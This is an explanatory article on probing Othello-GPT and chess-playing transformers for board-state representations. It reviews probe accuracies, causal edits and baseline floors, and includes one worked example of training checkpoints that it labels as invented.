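# When Othello and chess transformers learn the board: probe accuracy across training

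## The games, the models and the probes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have trained small transformers only on lists of moves from board games, mostly Othello and chess, without showing them the board or telling them the rules. Many of these groups then searched the networks' internal numbers for information about the board. Even so, a small classifier called a probe can read the contents of nearly every square from a fully trained network.

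The experiments bear on a dispute about whether language models only store statistics about which words tend to follow which, or also keep some description of the situation behind the text. Games are useful for testing this because the true position is always known. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) made this case for chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) extended it to Othello, which has simpler rules, in *Emergent World Representations*. Most work since then has studied fully trained networks, and much less has examined how networks come to represent the board during training.

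### What a list of moves gives away

In Othello, two players, black and white, place discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D5 and E4 and black on D4 and E5. Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any of the eight directions, between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Sixty squares are empty at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves.

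If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has three legal replies: C4, which turns the disc on D4 white; C6, which turns D5 back to white; and E6, which turns E5 white. If White chooses C6, the game record is "C5, C6". D5 does not appear in it, even though the disc there has changed colour twice.

In Othello, the occupied squares are the four centre squares plus every square played so far. Working out who owns each disc is much harder, because it depends on every flip since the start of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the move list does not record skipped turns, so counting moves does not always reveal even the colour of the latest disc.

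The network receives each move as a token, one item from a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues use 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The tokens are index numbers that don't indicate that C4 is next to B4, so the network has to learn the board's geometry from the games.

Chess notations differ in how much information about the board they give the network. In UCI notation (Universal Chess Interface), a move is its starting square followed by its destination. Toshniwal and colleagues make each square name a single token, so e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 becomes the six tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1 and f3. The move g1f3 shows which square emptied and which one filled, but a reader has to remember that a knight stood on g1. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) explain in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that UCI does not mark castling or check either. It names a piece only when a pawn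 promotes, as in a7a8q for promotion to a queen.

PGN (Portable Game Notation) is the usual format for published games. In PGN, the same three moves are written "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The N identifies a knight, but its starting square is missing, so the reader has to work out which of White's knights could reach f3. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, gives his networks PGN one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, so these three moves take up 13 tokens. A network trained on PGN is usually given a piece's type and must infer its starting square, while one trained on UCI is given the starting square and must infer the type. Based on the notations alone, without measurements, one would expect piece types to become readable at different points in training under the two formats.

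### The networks and their training

The standard Othello network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and represents each move internally as a vector of 512 numbers. It has about 25 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between human players. Unless otherwise specified, "Othello-GPT" means the copy trained on random games.

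Training repeats one procedure many millions of times. The network receives the opening moves of a game and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the move in the record, its loss is −log *p*. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss slightly. Since the moves are random, the best a network can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal ones. After Black's C5, that means one third each for C4, C6 and E6, with a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. A network can only reach that loss if it can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and because legality depends on the board, training favors keeping track of the discs.

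Good human players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, and Balogh and Jelasity argue that next-token training on their games cannot separate the two. Karvonen nevertheless trained two chess networks on 16 million human games from the public site Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million weights, the other had 16 layers and 50 million weights, and both used vectors of 512 numbers. He trained each for 600,000 steps, with 100 strings of up to 1,023 characters per step.

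To follow this process, a researcher saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The last checkpoint is the finished network.

### How a probe reads a square

The network keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from it and adds the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on one token position at a time. Information can only flow forward through the game, so the vector at move 20 depends only on moves 1 to 20. If the network keeps a record of the board after move 20, that vector is the natural place to look for it.

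The researcher replays the games with an ordinary program to obtain the true contents of each square, freezes the network, and trains a probe to predict those contents from the residual stream. A linear probe has no hidden layer. For one Othello square it consists of three vectors *b*, *w* and *e*, each with 512 numbers, for black, white and empty. Given the residual stream *x*, it multiplies *x* with each vector and turns the three results into probabilities with the softmax function:

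p(black) = exp(*b*·*x*) / [exp(*b*·*x*) + exp(*w*·*x*) + exp(*e*·*x*)]

The probe predicts the class with the highest probability, and its accuracy is the share of squares it classifies correctly in games not used to train it. A full board takes 64 such probes, or 192 vectors. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine separate pieces of information in *x*. This makes the probe more sensitive but harder to interpret, since it may compute part of the answer itself.

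To plot probe accuracy over training, researchers repeat the procedure at a series of checkpoints. They usually train a new probe at each checkpoint, because the directions in the residual stream that encode the board may change as the network's weights change.

### Where the Othello curves end

Before training, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 93.29% of the time. After training, the rate was 0.01% for the network trained on random games and 5.17% for the copy trained on human games. Memorizing the training games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on data that left out every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. The 0.01% is a generous measure because it counts only the network's first choice at each step. When Cao and colleagues sampled whole games from the network's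 probabilities, 885 out of 1,000 were legal throughout.

In the first experiments, linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, which was not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

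Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, higher than the nonlinear probe had reached with the old labels.

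| Depth in the network (accuracy in %, from Nanda and colleagues) | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

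The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't take into account whose turn it is. If the network stores "mine" along one direction, a black disc points along that direction on Black's turns and against it on White's. A linear probe has one fixed vector for black, so the two cases cancel out. It can still recognise empty squares, which made up about 53% of the labels in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that got all of those right and guessed at random between black and white for the rest would score about 76%, close to the 75% that the linear probe reaches with black, white and empty as labels. The hidden layer of a nonlinear probe can use the turn to work out the disc's colour.

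A linear probe with black and white labels would stay near 75% accuracy throughout training, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network never learned who owned the discs.

### Where the chess curves end

A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six piece types in either colour. Karvonen's linear probe for a square uses the same softmax formula, with 13 vectors instead of three. Following the mine/yours finding, he trained one set of 64 probes for positions at White's moves and another for positions at Black's. On 10,000 games not used to train the networks or the probes, the best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the 8-layer network and 99.6% for the 16-layer one. The networks' moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

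These percentages are per square, so 99.6% still means about one wrong square for every four boards, and 99.1% means more than one for every two. Errors also varied slightly by piece. Karvonen's F1 scores, which penalise both missed pieces and false alarms, ranged from 0.973 for the opponent's rooks to 0.998 for the mover's own king in the 8-layer network. Because all piece types end with similarly high scores, any difference in how quickly they become readable has to be found earlier in training.

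A network may not use the board state that a probe can read from its activations. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues added probe vectors to the residual stream to change the colour of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Karvonen deleted a chess piece in the same way, and 92% of the 16-layer network's moves were then legal on the altered board, up from about 41%.

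Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks with UCI notation and found that in most of them the board that a linear probe extracts plays no causal role in the predictions. Their disagreement with Karvonen may come partly from probing the last layer. In his 8-layer network, an edit at the fifth layer alone succeeded 85.5% of the time, while an edit at the last layer succeeded 42.5% of the time, barely above the rate with no edit. Still, their networks differ from his in notation, size and training data, and it remains open whether chess networks use the board that a probe extracts.

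### Repeat measurements

Later papers have reproduced the Othello result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe on 10,000 test games. After the experimenters removed the probe's directions from the residual stream, a newly trained probe scored 33%, no better than chance, so the network seems to hold no second linear copy of the board at that layer. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports 99%, and Cao and colleagues obtained between 99.4% and 99.5% at each of the last three layers.

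All three used the existing Othello-GPT, so they confirm the measurement but cannot show whether another training run would produce the same result. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It trained networks of the same shape from scratch, on Othello and on variants with altered rules, and linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked again. In a network trained on both Othello and a variant, the Othello probes were about 99% accurate at the fifth layer on move lists legal in both games. Each network was trained only once. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) retrained seven larger or differently built language models and got illegal-move rates below 0.1% on the full set of random games, but it compared the models' internal vectors with one another and did not train board probes of this kind.

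### Order and pace

One question that measurements at the start and end of training leave open is the order in which board facts become readable. These facts differ in how much computation they require: whether a square is occupied, which piece or colour stands on it, whether the latest move flipped its disc (in Othello), and whether an enemy piece attacks it (in chess). The rules suggest that occupied squares should become readable first, since in Othello a tally of past moves is enough to identify them. Only measurements at successive checkpoints can show whether real networks follow such an order and whether it stays the same from one run to the next.

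The other question is whether probe accuracy on a board fact climbs steadily throughout training or stays flat for a long time and then rises within a small part of it. A final score of 99.6% is compatible with both. That score also needs a baseline, because, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*, a raw probe score means little until one knows what simple inputs already predict.

In the table above, the last column rises from 90.9% to 99.6% across the layers of one trained network as it processes a move. These eight numbers don't show how accuracy changed during training, because a network could acquire its layers' abilities in a different order, or all at once.

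Training steps aren't comparable between the studies either. Karvonen's chess networks saw 60 million strings in 600,000 steps. Chawla and colleagues went through 20 million games 250 times in batches of 4,096, for a total of 5 billion games in about 1.2 million steps, and they note that training had converged well before the end. Even if both networks needed the same number of games to learn the board, the rise in probe accuracy could take up a tenth of one run and a much smaller share of the other.

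## Occupied, owned, flipped and attacked squares

One earlier move can settle whether an Othello square is empty, but who owns a disc depends on much of the game. Chess has a similar gap between easy and hard facts, although the notation changes which facts are easy. The rules determine how much work it takes to compute each fact, while probes on trained networks show how deep in the network the fact becomes readable.

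### Three moves of Othello

Discs never leave an Othello board, so a square stays occupied once somebody has played there. A single attention step can find that move because the attention heads at the current token can attend to every earlier token at once, and those tokens need no prior processing.

For a disc's colour, write black as +1 and white as −1. If a disc arrived with colour *c*₀ and has flipped *F* times since, its colour now is

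*c* = *c*₀ · (−1)^*F*

Missing one flip gives the wrong colour, and missing two gives the right one by accident. *F* is hard to work out because whether a move flips a disc depends on the colours of the other discs in its line, and those colours depend on earlier flips.

A flipped square is one whose disc changed colour on the latest move. If the previous board is known, identifying flipped squares requires only the latest move.

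Suppose Black opens at C5, White replies at C4 and Black plays C3.

| After | To move | Black discs | White discs | Flipped | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | D4, E5 | D5, E4 | – | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| C5 | White | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | D5 | E4 | C5, D4, D5, E5 |
| C4 | Black | C5, D5, E5 | C4, D4, E4 | D4 | C5, D5, E5 | C4, D4, E4 |
| C3 | White | C3, C4, C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | C4, D4 | E4 | C3, C4, C5, D4, D5, E5 |

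Black's last move traps C4 against C5 in the column and D4 against E5 on the diagonal. Recording each disc's colour when it is placed and ignoring all flips would give the wrong final colour only for C4 and D5. D4 flips twice and ends up black, as it began, so ignoring its flips causes no error. This shortcut gets most of the board right, so it serves as a baseline for probe scores.

The labels in the last two columns change differently from the black and white ones. E5 stays black throughout, but its label alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move. D4 changes colour on the last move and keeps the label "yours". When no turn is skipped, a disc's label changes with every move unless the disc flips, in which case it is "yours" both before and after the move.

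An ordinary program would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, since it would need about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. Each layer can use what the previous layer computed at earlier moves, so results can build on one another only eight times. The network therefore has to handle many flips in parallel.

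### What a chess move changes

In chess, a square is occupied if a piece stands on it. Unlike in Othello, an occupied square can become empty again. An ordinary move empties one square and fills another. A capture also empties the starting square, but the destination stays occupied, now by a different piece.

With UCI notation, a reader can usually tell whether a square is occupied from its last appearance in the move list. The square is empty if it last appeared as a starting square, occupied if it last appeared as a destination, and unchanged from the start of the game if it never appeared. This is only slightly harder than finding empty squares in Othello.

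Castling and en passant captures break the rule. When White castles kingside, the move is recorded as e1g1, which covers only the king, but the rook also moves from h1 to f1. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, and moves to the square the enemy pawn skipped. If Black plays d7d5 when White has a pawn on e5, White can answer e5d6, which removes the black pawn from d5 even though d5 isn't part of the recorded move. A reader who knew only the general rule would wrongly leave the rook on h1 and the black pawn on d5.

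A chess piece usually keeps its type when it moves. After g1f3 and later f3e5, the piece on e5 can be traced back through f3 to g1, where a knight starts, so it is a knight. Each further move by the same piece adds a step to trace. A promoted pawn becomes another piece, so its starting square no longer identifies its type.

Promotions are also rare. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on UCI records of 94 million Lichess games. A promotion occurs in about a third of games, but only about one token in a thousand is a promotion letter. The network's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, and most of the illegal moves came immediately after promotions.

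In PGN the letter identifies the piece type, so there is no chain of moves to follow. The hard part is finding the square the piece left. If White has knights on c3 and f3 and plays "Ne5", only the f3 knight can reach e5. A reader needs to know where both knights were and how knights move to conclude that f3 is now empty.

Some facts about a chess position aren't visible on the board. A player may castle only if the king and the rook in question have never moved, so two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces with different castling rights. These rights are easy to work out from a list of UCI moves, because White keeps the right to castle kingside exactly as long as neither e1 nor h1 has appeared in the list. A pawn can be captured en passant only on the move immediately after its double step.

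### Attacked squares and discs at risk

An enemy piece attacks a chess square, occupied or empty, if it could capture something there on the current board. By convention this holds even if the piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king. The squares that a knight, king or pawn attacks depend only on the piece's location, type and colour. For bishops, rooks and queens, every square between the piece and its target must also be empty.

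A single move can therefore change the status of squares far from the piece's start and end squares. When White opens with e2e4, it attacks seven new squares. The bishop now attacks c4, b5 and a6, the queen attacks g4 and h5, and the pawn attacks d5 and f5. A network that tracks attacks has to represent where each piece stands and compute which squares it attacks.

Attacked squares in chess are more like Othello discs that the player to move could flip than like flipped squares. Both flipped and attacked squares involve capture, but flipped squares are those whose discs the latest move has already turned over. After C5, C4, C3, for example, White could flip C4 and D4 by playing B4, D5 by playing C6, or E5 by playing E6. Of these four black discs, only C4 and D4 are on flipped squares, because Black's move to C3 has just turned them over.

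Even this equivalent is only approximate, so results on flipped squares in Othello can't stand in for results on attacked squares in chess. A chess piece captures by moving onto its target, whereas an Othello player places a disc on an empty square and may flip several discs at once. An Othello disc is at risk when a line through it has an empty square at one end and one of the mover's discs at the other. A chess attack depends on the attacker and the squares between it and its target.

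### Empty and flipped squares in Othello-GPT

The claim that one attention step is enough to identify empty squares holds up well in the trained network. Nanda and colleagues tested a probe that predicts only whether a square is empty. It was right 76.8% of the time on the vector that enters the first layer, and 98.9% of the time after that layer's attention heads had added their output.

They also compared what those heads write into the residual stream for each move with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 means opposite directions. So when a player plays on a square, the heads write something close to "not empty" into the vectors of later moves. Some of the heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is enough to tell who placed each disc but not who owns it now.

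This result also shows that depth 0 in Nanda and colleagues' tables must mean the output of the first layer, which includes information from earlier moves. At that depth, their probe for mine, yours and empty was already 90.9% accurate. The vector that enters the first layer contains only the move number and the latest move, and always guessing a square's most common content at a given move number is 61.8% accurate.

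Flipped squares take longer to become readable. Nanda and colleagues report F1 scores for them because so few squares flip on any one move. In the example, C3 flips two of the 64 squares, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would be 96.9% accurate but have an F1 of zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, the F1 of their linear probe rose from 74.8 at depth 0 through 85.8, 91.6, 94.8 and 96.4 to a peak of 97.1 at depth 5, then fell slightly to 96.3 at the end. This peak isn't directly comparable with the 99.6 for ownership, which is an accuracy over all squares, so the gap doesn't show that flips are harder to read.

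The network seems to use this information about flips. When Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square, the predicted moves shifted towards those legal on a board without that flip. The predictions averaged 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit. Editing the disc's owner directly had a stronger effect.

Cao and colleagues measured how flipping a disc changes the model's record of who owns it. They collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flipped exactly one disc, and paired each of those moves with another legal move that left the disc unflipped. Both moves in a pair had the same history and the same mover. The gap between the probe's pre-softmax scores for "mine" and "theirs" at that disc differed by 13.98 between the two moves, which is a very large difference.

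We only partly know how the network makes these updates. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron, found by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that responds when A4 was just played and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't check colours, so it will sometimes be wrong, for example when A4 was legal because of a different line. If many neurons work like this, the network gets ownership right by adding up rough rules rather than replaying the game as a program would.

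### From the board to legal moves

Legal moves depend on who owns which disc, so one would expect the network to compute the board state before the legal moves. The neuron results largely fit this expectation. The work on rule-based neurons fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with the contents of the squares, the latest move and the flipped squares as inputs. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0). Many of these neurons respond to a particular pattern that makes a move legal. The paper concludes that layers 0 to 4 mostly compute the board state and layers 5 and 6 mostly identify legal moves.

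To test this, the experimenters chose two lines that could each make the same move legal and switched off the neurons that matched one of them. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where the matched line made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where the other line did. This tenfold difference supports the link between neurons and patterns. But the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than nine out of ten cases where the matched line made it legal, so the network must have other ways to recognise it.

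Late in the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, the reverse of the expected order. For each position, Nanda and colleagues recorded the layer at which their probe first got all 64 squares right and the layer at which the network's top choices first matched the legal moves. The reversal became increasingly common from about move 30 onwards. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every remaining empty square is a legal move, so a crude rule may be enough to predict the moves. The network still used the board in these late positions, since editing a disc changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without the edit.

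Cao and colleagues found a different mismatch between what is simple by the rules and what a probe can read. In computer-generated games of random legal moves, they replaced single moves with illegal ones of three types:

- a move onto an occupied square;
- a move onto an empty square that traps nothing for either player;
- a move that would be legal only for the opponent.

A linear probe at layer 5 distinguished these types of illegal move from each other and from legal moves with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Its lowest F1, 0.64, was for moves onto occupied squares, even though detecting that violation takes the least knowledge of the board and occupancy itself is almost perfectly readable after one attention step. The training data contained no illegal moves, which may be why the network has no clear signal for this one.

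### Fifteen properties of a chess position

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) report the broadest set of chess measurements in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained linear probes for 15 properties on activations from an 8-layer chess network that reads PGN, taken after the sixth layer and just before White's moves. They repeated this on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The three castling properties had identical scores, so they share a row in the table.

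| Property (linear-probe F1, from Karvonen and colleagues) | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Player to move has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Castling rights (any, kingside, queenside) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Piece on each square, starting squares left out | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.96 | 0.82 |
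| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Player to move can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Six of the 15 properties score below 0.95. All six require working out where pieces can go, while most of the properties that score 1.00 concern which pieces remain or have moved. Check also scores 1.00, although it depends on where pieces can go. PGN marks a check with a plus sign, so the probe may only be detecting a character that the network has just read. UCI doesn't mark checks, so a network trained on it would have to compute them.

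The score of 0.96 for attacked squares is less impressive than it looks, because a probe on random weights already reaches 0.82, presumably because the same squares near the opponent's pieces are attacked in game after game. A probe for a more specific kind of attack, whether the player to move can capture the queen, scores only 0.66. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since F1 tends to be lower for rare events at the same rate of false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent the six weaker properties linearly, and leave open whether it represents them at all.

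These measurements come from one depth, so they can't show whether piece identity becomes readable at an earlier layer than attacks do. Davis and colleagues measured every layer, but only for piece identity. Their probe chose among the 13 possible contents of a square and was 78% accurate on the vector that enters the first layer. Accuracy rose to 85% after two layers, 90% after three and 95% after six, stayed there for two more layers, then fell to 93% or 94%. Even the peak is below the 99% that Karvonen found with PGN. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Davis and colleagues took their probe data from the last five tokens of each game and trained separate probes for each stage of a move, including stages at which a player has named a starting square but no destination.

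Piece identity combines type and colour, which a network could store separately. The January 2026 preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes* tested this by training one probe for type and another for colour. Adding the vector for "knight" to the vector for "white" closely approximated the joint probe's vector for "white knight", and the same held for the other pieces. The network therefore seems to represent type and colour along separate directions. One could become readable before the other, but the test compared vector directions, not probe accuracy.

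The preprint also found that scores for probes reading the board peaked at layers 7 and 8, while edits to the network's representation of the board worked best between layers 3 and 7. Its proposed explanation is that an earlier edit comes before the network has stored the relevant fact, and a later one comes after the network has used it.

### Layers are not training steps

In finished networks, then, empty Othello squares become readable in earlier layers than flips do, and both come before most of the computation of legal moves. This order across layers doesn't show the order in which the network learned them. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) ask how such models build their picture of the game "during training", but their results all come from comparing the layers of a trained Othello network, not from checkpoints earlier in training. They report that probe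 accuracy rises with depth in two runs. They also looked for signs of stable discs, which no later move can flip, and found them mostly in layers 2 to 4, with some variation between runs.

The order across layers arises because, when a network processes a move, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Training is not restricted this way, because every gradient step can adjust all the layers together.

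*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in Othello transformers with a single layer and a single attention head. Such a network has no sequence of layers to compare, but it still learns the representation over thousands of training steps, and only its checkpoints could show in what order.

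## What a probe score at one checkpoint shows

Karvonen and colleagues probed a trained chess network for the piece on each square and for the squares the opponent attacks. The F1 score for pieces was 0.98, compared with 0.26 in a network with random weights. For attacked squares it was 0.96, compared with 0.82. If a researcher plotted both scores across training and called a fact readable once its score passed 0.8, attacked squares would count as readable before pieces, but only because their score was already above 0.8 before the first training step.

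Raw scores for different board facts therefore aren't directly comparable. Each fact needs its own baseline, set by how much of the score comes from information that doesn't require tracking the board.

### Scores before training

The simplest way for a probe to get a high score is to always predict a common class. After *n* moves, an Othello board has 60 − *n* empty squares, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is right on (60 − *n*)/64 of the board. That is 78% after 10 moves, 47% after 30 and 16% after 50. The probe's average accuracy depends on which positions the researcher samples. It was about 53% in Li and colleagues' data, while Garg puts chance accuracy at 46% for positions drawn at random from whole games.

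The move number helps further, because central squares fill up before corners do. Nanda and colleagues' 61.8% baseline comes from this, and classifiers that Garg trained on the move number and the square's position got 62%.

An untrained network's attention heads have random weights, so they don't strongly favour any earlier move, and they write roughly an average of scrambled move vectors into the residual stream. Random vectors of 512 numbers are almost perpendicular to one another, so a linear probe should be able to recover, at least roughly, which moves have occurred. In Othello, that is enough to find many of the empty squares.

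Karvonen measured this baseline for chess. Linear probes on networks with random weights classified 75.0% of squares correctly with 8 layers and 74.7% with 16. In the untrained 8-layer network, the F1 varied by piece: 0.82 for blank squares, 0.68 for the mover's own king, 0.64 for the mover's pawns and 0.49 for the mover's bishops. All of these end above 0.99 after training, so the bishop score has much further to rise than the king score. If both passed 0.75 at different checkpoints, the gap might reflect only the king's higher starting score.

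Much of the untrained network's score probably comes from pieces that haven't moved. When Karvonen and colleagues left out the starting squares, the F1 for pieces on an untrained network fell to 0.26, well below any of the F1 scores for single piece types.

For Othello, Nanda and colleagues report a much lower baseline: their linear probe on a network with random weights was right on 34% to 37% of squares, depending on the layer. That is close to the one in three that random guessing among three labels would give. Always answering "empty" would do better, so the figure is hard to take as a measure of what an untrained network contains. Li and colleagues' linear probe, by contrast, did almost as well on an untrained network as on the trained one. An accuracy curve that started from 35% would show a steep early rise that a better-fitted probe might not show.

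A probe score depends on the method as well as the network. Karvonen and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn, without board labels, to rebuild the residual stream from a few active features at a time. They reconstructed the board using only features that identify a square's content with at least 95% precision, and didn't score empty squares. This reconstruction scored 0.01 for chess and 0.08 for Othello on random weights, against 0.85 and 0.95 on the trained networks. A second measure takes the best F1 that any single feature reaches for each board fact and averages over the facts. On this measure, chess rose from 0.11 on random weights to 0.48 after training, and Othello from 0.27 to 0.52. An untrained chess network can thus score 75% or almost nothing, depending on the classifier and on whether empty squares count. A baseline is useful only if it comes from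 the same kind of probe, layer and positions as the score it is compared with.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg turns this into a formula. The floor is the accuracy that simple inputs allow without the computation in question. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes

headroom share = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

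A share of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple inputs (the floor), and a share of 1 means that it recovers all the available information (the ceiling). A probe can also do worse than the floor, which gives a negative share. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

The floor depends on what counts as simple, so Garg sets up three, each containing the information in the one before:

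- O1 has the move number and the square's position.
- O2 adds whether either player chose the square in the last four moves, who did, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- O3 adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, whether that was the player now to move or the opponent, and how many moves ago.

O3 amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Any probe accuracy above O3's must come from accounting for flips.

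Garg estimated the floors by drawing eight positions from each of 1,000 games of random legal moves and training several kinds of classifier to predict every square from these summaries alone. Each floor is the accuracy of the classifier that did best on a separate set of games. Probes on the released Othello-GPT used the same positions. The floors in the table are for mine/yours/empty labels, and those for black/white/empty labels are within 0.01 of them.

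| Information allowed (from Garg) | Floor, all squares | Floor, occupied squares | Headroom share, linear mine/yours/empty | Headroom share, linear black/white/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: move number and position | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| O2: with recent moves | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| O3: board without flips | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.92 | −0.30 |

The linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was 74.5% accurate, which is lower than a classifier can achieve using only who placed each disc. When the labels were mine, yours and empty, accuracy was 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from O3 to 100%.

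The black/white probe's floor came from boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, so the comparison may be unfair to the probe. Garg repeated it with linear classifiers throughout. The floors fell to 0.762 for black/white/empty and 0.803 for mine/yours/empty, and the headroom shares became −0.07 and 0.93. When Garg added the residual stream to a linear classifier that already had the O3 summary, accuracy changed by −0.001 for black and white labels and by +0.180 for mine and yours. The black/white probe's score therefore contains no sign of flips under either floor, while the mine/yours probe's score clearly does.

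The 92% still depends on using O3 as the baseline. Garg notes that a summary with a rough rule for flips would raise the baseline and reduce the probe's share. The rule-based neurons described earlier suggest that the network relies heavily on such rough rules, so a high share above O3 is good evidence that the network computes flips but weaker evidence that it computes them exactly.

### An invented training run

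Garg's measurements are all from the finished Othello-GPT. The three checkpoints below and their accuracies are invented to show how the floors would affect a training curve. Only the floors of 0.62 and 0.81 are measurements.

At the first invented checkpoint, a probe that classifies each square as mine, yours or empty gets every empty square right but does no better than chance on who owns each disc. With 46% of squares empty, its accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. At the second checkpoint, the probe is as accurate on the discs as the O3 summary. At the third, its accuracy on the discs is halfway between that of the O3 summary and 100%.

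| Invented checkpoint | Accuracy | Headroom share above O1 | Headroom share above O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty squares right, owners guessed | 0.73 | (0.73 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.29 | (0.73 − 0.81)/0.19 = −0.42 |
| Level with the board without flips | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Halfway from there to a perfect board | 0.905 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first row has a negative share above O3 even though the invented network has learned everything about which squares are occupied. A negative share therefore means that the score gives no evidence of flips, not that the network has learned nothing.

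Comparing when two facts become readable requires a single point on each curve. A convenient choice is the onset, the first checkpoint at which a fact's headroom share reaches one half. In the invented run, the onset is the second checkpoint when measured above O1 and the third when measured above O3. The halfway point above O1 happens to be almost exactly the O3 floor, so a researcher who used O1 could announce that the network had learned who owns the discs when its score could be reached without accounting for any flips.

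No single floor suits every fact. O3 already determines whether an Othello square is empty, so for that fact the floor equals the ceiling, the headroom is zero and the formula can't be used. Occupancy needs a lower floor, such as O1. Flipped squares need one that uses the latest move, because a disc out of line with that move can't have flipped. Garg recommends choosing the floor based on the question before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested floors where the choice isn't obvious. Onsets measured against different floors relate to different questions, and their order is only as reliable as the match between those floors.

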